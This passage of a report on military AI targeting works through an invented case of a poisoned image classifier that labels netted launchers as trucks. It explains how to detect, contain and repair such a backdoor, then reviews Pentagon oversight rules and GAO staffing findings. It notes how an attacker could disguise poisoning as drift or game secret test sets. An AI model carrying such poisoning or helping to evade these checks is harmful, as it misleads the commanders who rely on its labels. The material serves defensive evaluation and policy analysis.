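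The NSA and its partners suggest combining several distinct models, so that poisoned data affects only some of them. This works only if the models really are distinct. If two out of three learned from the doctored photographs, a majority vote will pick the false label. The agencies also warn that a model can inherit faults from the model it was built on, so two products with different names may share a weakness.

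A buyer can roughly judge how independent two models are by comparing their mistakes on the same test. If each gets 25 of 500 images wrong and the mistakes are unrelated, they should have only one or two in common. If they have 12 in common, the models probably share training data, or the same images are hard for both. Either way, the second model is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

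The cell also keeps 500 images with known answers and runs the software on them every morning. Suppose five of the images show launchers under the netting, and the June version labels all five as trucks. The total score falls by only one percentage point, but staff can compare each answer with the previous day's, so they should notice that those five changed on the day of the update.

This cell has no such images in its set, so the morning tests show nothing unusual for 18 days. Fixed tests reveal only the kinds of failure they include, so there is good reason to add cases after every incident. The cell should also keep the images secret, since an attacker who obtained them could make sure the software still got them right. With a language model, staff would have to ask each question several times, because its answers vary by chance.

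The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for telling whether a change in performance comes from an attack or from drift, a gradual mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. Slow decline suggests drift, and a sudden change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't help much against subtle manipulation, because an attacker could spread the damage over several updates so that it looks like drift. Innocent changes can also be sudden. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, presumably overnight.

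The cell can limit the damage before it knows the cause. On 19 June its commander orders analysts to personally examine every vehicle under netting. There are about 15 of these a day, and examining them takes 90 minutes at six minutes each. Examining all 1,000 vehicles would take 100 hours a day, but six people working ten hours each have only 60. The cell can also go back to the May version if somebody kept a copy.

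A more serious attack might force the cell to work without any software. Its staff could then examine at most 600 vehicles a day and would have to choose which 400 to ignore. If they practise working this way one day a month, they will already have made that choice, will know whether 600 is realistic, and will keep the skills they need to notice when the software is wrong.

### After somebody finds the fault

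The cell now has to find out which of its past decisions relied on a false label. Each label records the version that produced it, and 18,000 came from the June version. Engineers run the May version on the same images, which takes computer time but hardly any staff time, and find that the two versions label 240 vehicles differently.

| What staff check | Number of vehicles | Time at six minutes each |
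|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle since 1 June | 18,000 | 1,800 hours |
| Vehicles that the two versions label differently | 240 | 24 hours |
| Random sample of vehicles that both versions call trucks | 300 | 30 hours |

Among the 240, analysts find 31 launchers that the June version had called trucks. The random sample, included in case someone had corrupted the May version too, contains no launchers. The analysts can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the vehicles that both versions call trucks are really launchers. If there are 12,000 such vehicles, up to 120 could still be launchers. The true number is probably much lower, because launchers are rare, but the cell can't be sure it has found them all.

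The 31 false labels caused harm only if somebody acted on them. According to the cell's records, 22 led to nothing, six went into a summary for a neighbouring brigade, and three influenced the route of a supply convoy that leaves tomorrow. The commander deals with the convoy first. If the cell had deleted its images after a week, or copied labels into reports without their version numbers, it could not have traced most of this and might have had to treat three weeks of work as suspect.

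Users then need to know what failed and what did not. A good notice gives the dates, the kind of vehicle and the number of false labels found. It also covers how staff checked the other labels and what users should do about netted vehicles in the meantime. A vague warning that someone may have compromised the software would probably do more damage to trust, since users would have to doubt every label. If a precise notice leaks, however, the adversary learns which trick has stopped working.

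The cell should decide in advance what the software must do to return to full service, since a commander who wants it back will be tempted to settle for less. The supplier should identify the cause, or at least narrow it down, and fix it. Retraining the model without the library's photographs removes the source of the fault. The supplier might instead offer a short round of further training on extra clean photographs, but the backdoor experiments described earlier suggest that this would reduce the fault slowly, if at all. The NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples while a model is being trained, but not as a repair for a finished one.

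The repaired version then has to pass the old test cases and new ones with netted launchers. If it identifies 59 netted launchers without a miss, the cell can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the cell would need 299 correct identifications in a row. Few armies have that many suitable photographs of an enemy's launchers, so the cell may have to park its own vehicles under netting and photograph them. It could also run the new version alongside its analysts for two weeks without acting on the results. One named officer should then decide whether to restore it.

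### What the official rules cover

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to software that only recommends targets. They want to extend it so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to choose the target. They would also require legal reviews and logs that auditors can read, including the model's written reasoning. These logs would help investigators a good deal, although the written reasoning doesn't always show what determined the model's answer.

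The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also sets rules for operational tests, which examine how AI-enabled systems perform in realistic use. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on testing during development. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that Congress has told the department to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models.

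The office that issued the 2024 manual has since lost many of its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, still well below its earlier size. It had 173 weapon programmes to oversee that year, almost four per position. The GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee them, and staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes than before.

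Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, set up with the Pentagon in 2023. The centre works on ways to measure whether operators' trust in a system matches what it can do. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. These apply to AI across defence, so unlike the American directive they cover decision-support software, and they make named senior officers responsible for it.

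### Three people out of ten

In October 2026 the GAO examined how well the Pentagon follows its own principles for "responsible AI", its term for the safe and lawful use of the technology. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The working council meant to help parts of the Pentagon solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four of those parts told the auditors they had run into difficulties during the gap.

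The auditors also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. This is probably the most worrying answer for anyone concerned about manipulation, because a system corrupted after passing its tests will look sound until somebody checks it again. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which is less alarming because a careful team ought to find some.

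Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the broadcaster that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

The staffing figure is more solid evidence, and the shortage has no obvious remedy. The Pentagon agreed to address it and to give the council a charter, but officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. The Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out.

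### Do checks forfeit the advantage of AI?

In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks".

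There is a serious argument for this, because soldiers can die when a useful tool arrives late as well as when a tool is wrong. The strategy also calls for feedback from operators within days, frequent updates, and parts that engineers can replace quickly. These would help after an attack, since a corrupted model does less harm if someone can replace it within a week. Long tests are also not necessarily good ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how it performs in operations.

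Operators can report only the errors they notice, so analysts in the invented case would have given the June version good reviews for 18 days. The strategy's measures of success include how fast the Pentagon deploys AI and how much people use it, and neither would have revealed the fault. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could reveal such a fault if somebody checks whether the outputs were right.

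Critics reply that checks are part of what makes AI useful. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. The Pentagon used to make a similar argument. The GAO notes that in its 2022 plan, the Pentagon expected responsible AI to speed up adoption by overcoming users' hesitancy. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports the GAO's warning that the staff shortage could itself slow the spread of AI.

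Balis and O'Neill agree with the critics only in part. They think AI can't succeed in military decision-making unless operators, commanders, politicians and the public trust it, but they doubt that more human control over the technology will prevent misuse. They would rather change how headquarters work and teach commanders enough about AI to challenge it.

People seem more likely to use unchecked AI systems poorly than to avoid them. Maven, for example, has spread quickly although the Pentagon has published very little about its accuracy. Without checks, users have no way of knowing when to stop trusting a system.

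How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update would prevent two serious errors a day, and a corrupted version would cause 200 before anyone noticed. Two weeks of testing would allow 28 errors that the update could have prevented, so it is worthwhile only if there is more than a 14% chance that the update is corrupt and the test will reveal it. That is high for a routine update, and the Pentagon's leaders may well be right on this point. One day of automatic tests would allow only two errors, and is worthwhile if that chance is above 1%. The Pentagon could also give each update to a single unit first, which would limit the harm from a bad one without delaying the other units for long.

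Many of the other measures hardly slow anyone down. Keeping logs, signing data, storing the previous version and running test cases overnight add no time to the minute an analyst spends on each vehicle, and neither would filling seven vacant posts. The two sides conflict much more directly over Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process. A cell of 20 people can't do that while deciding on 1,000 targets an hour.
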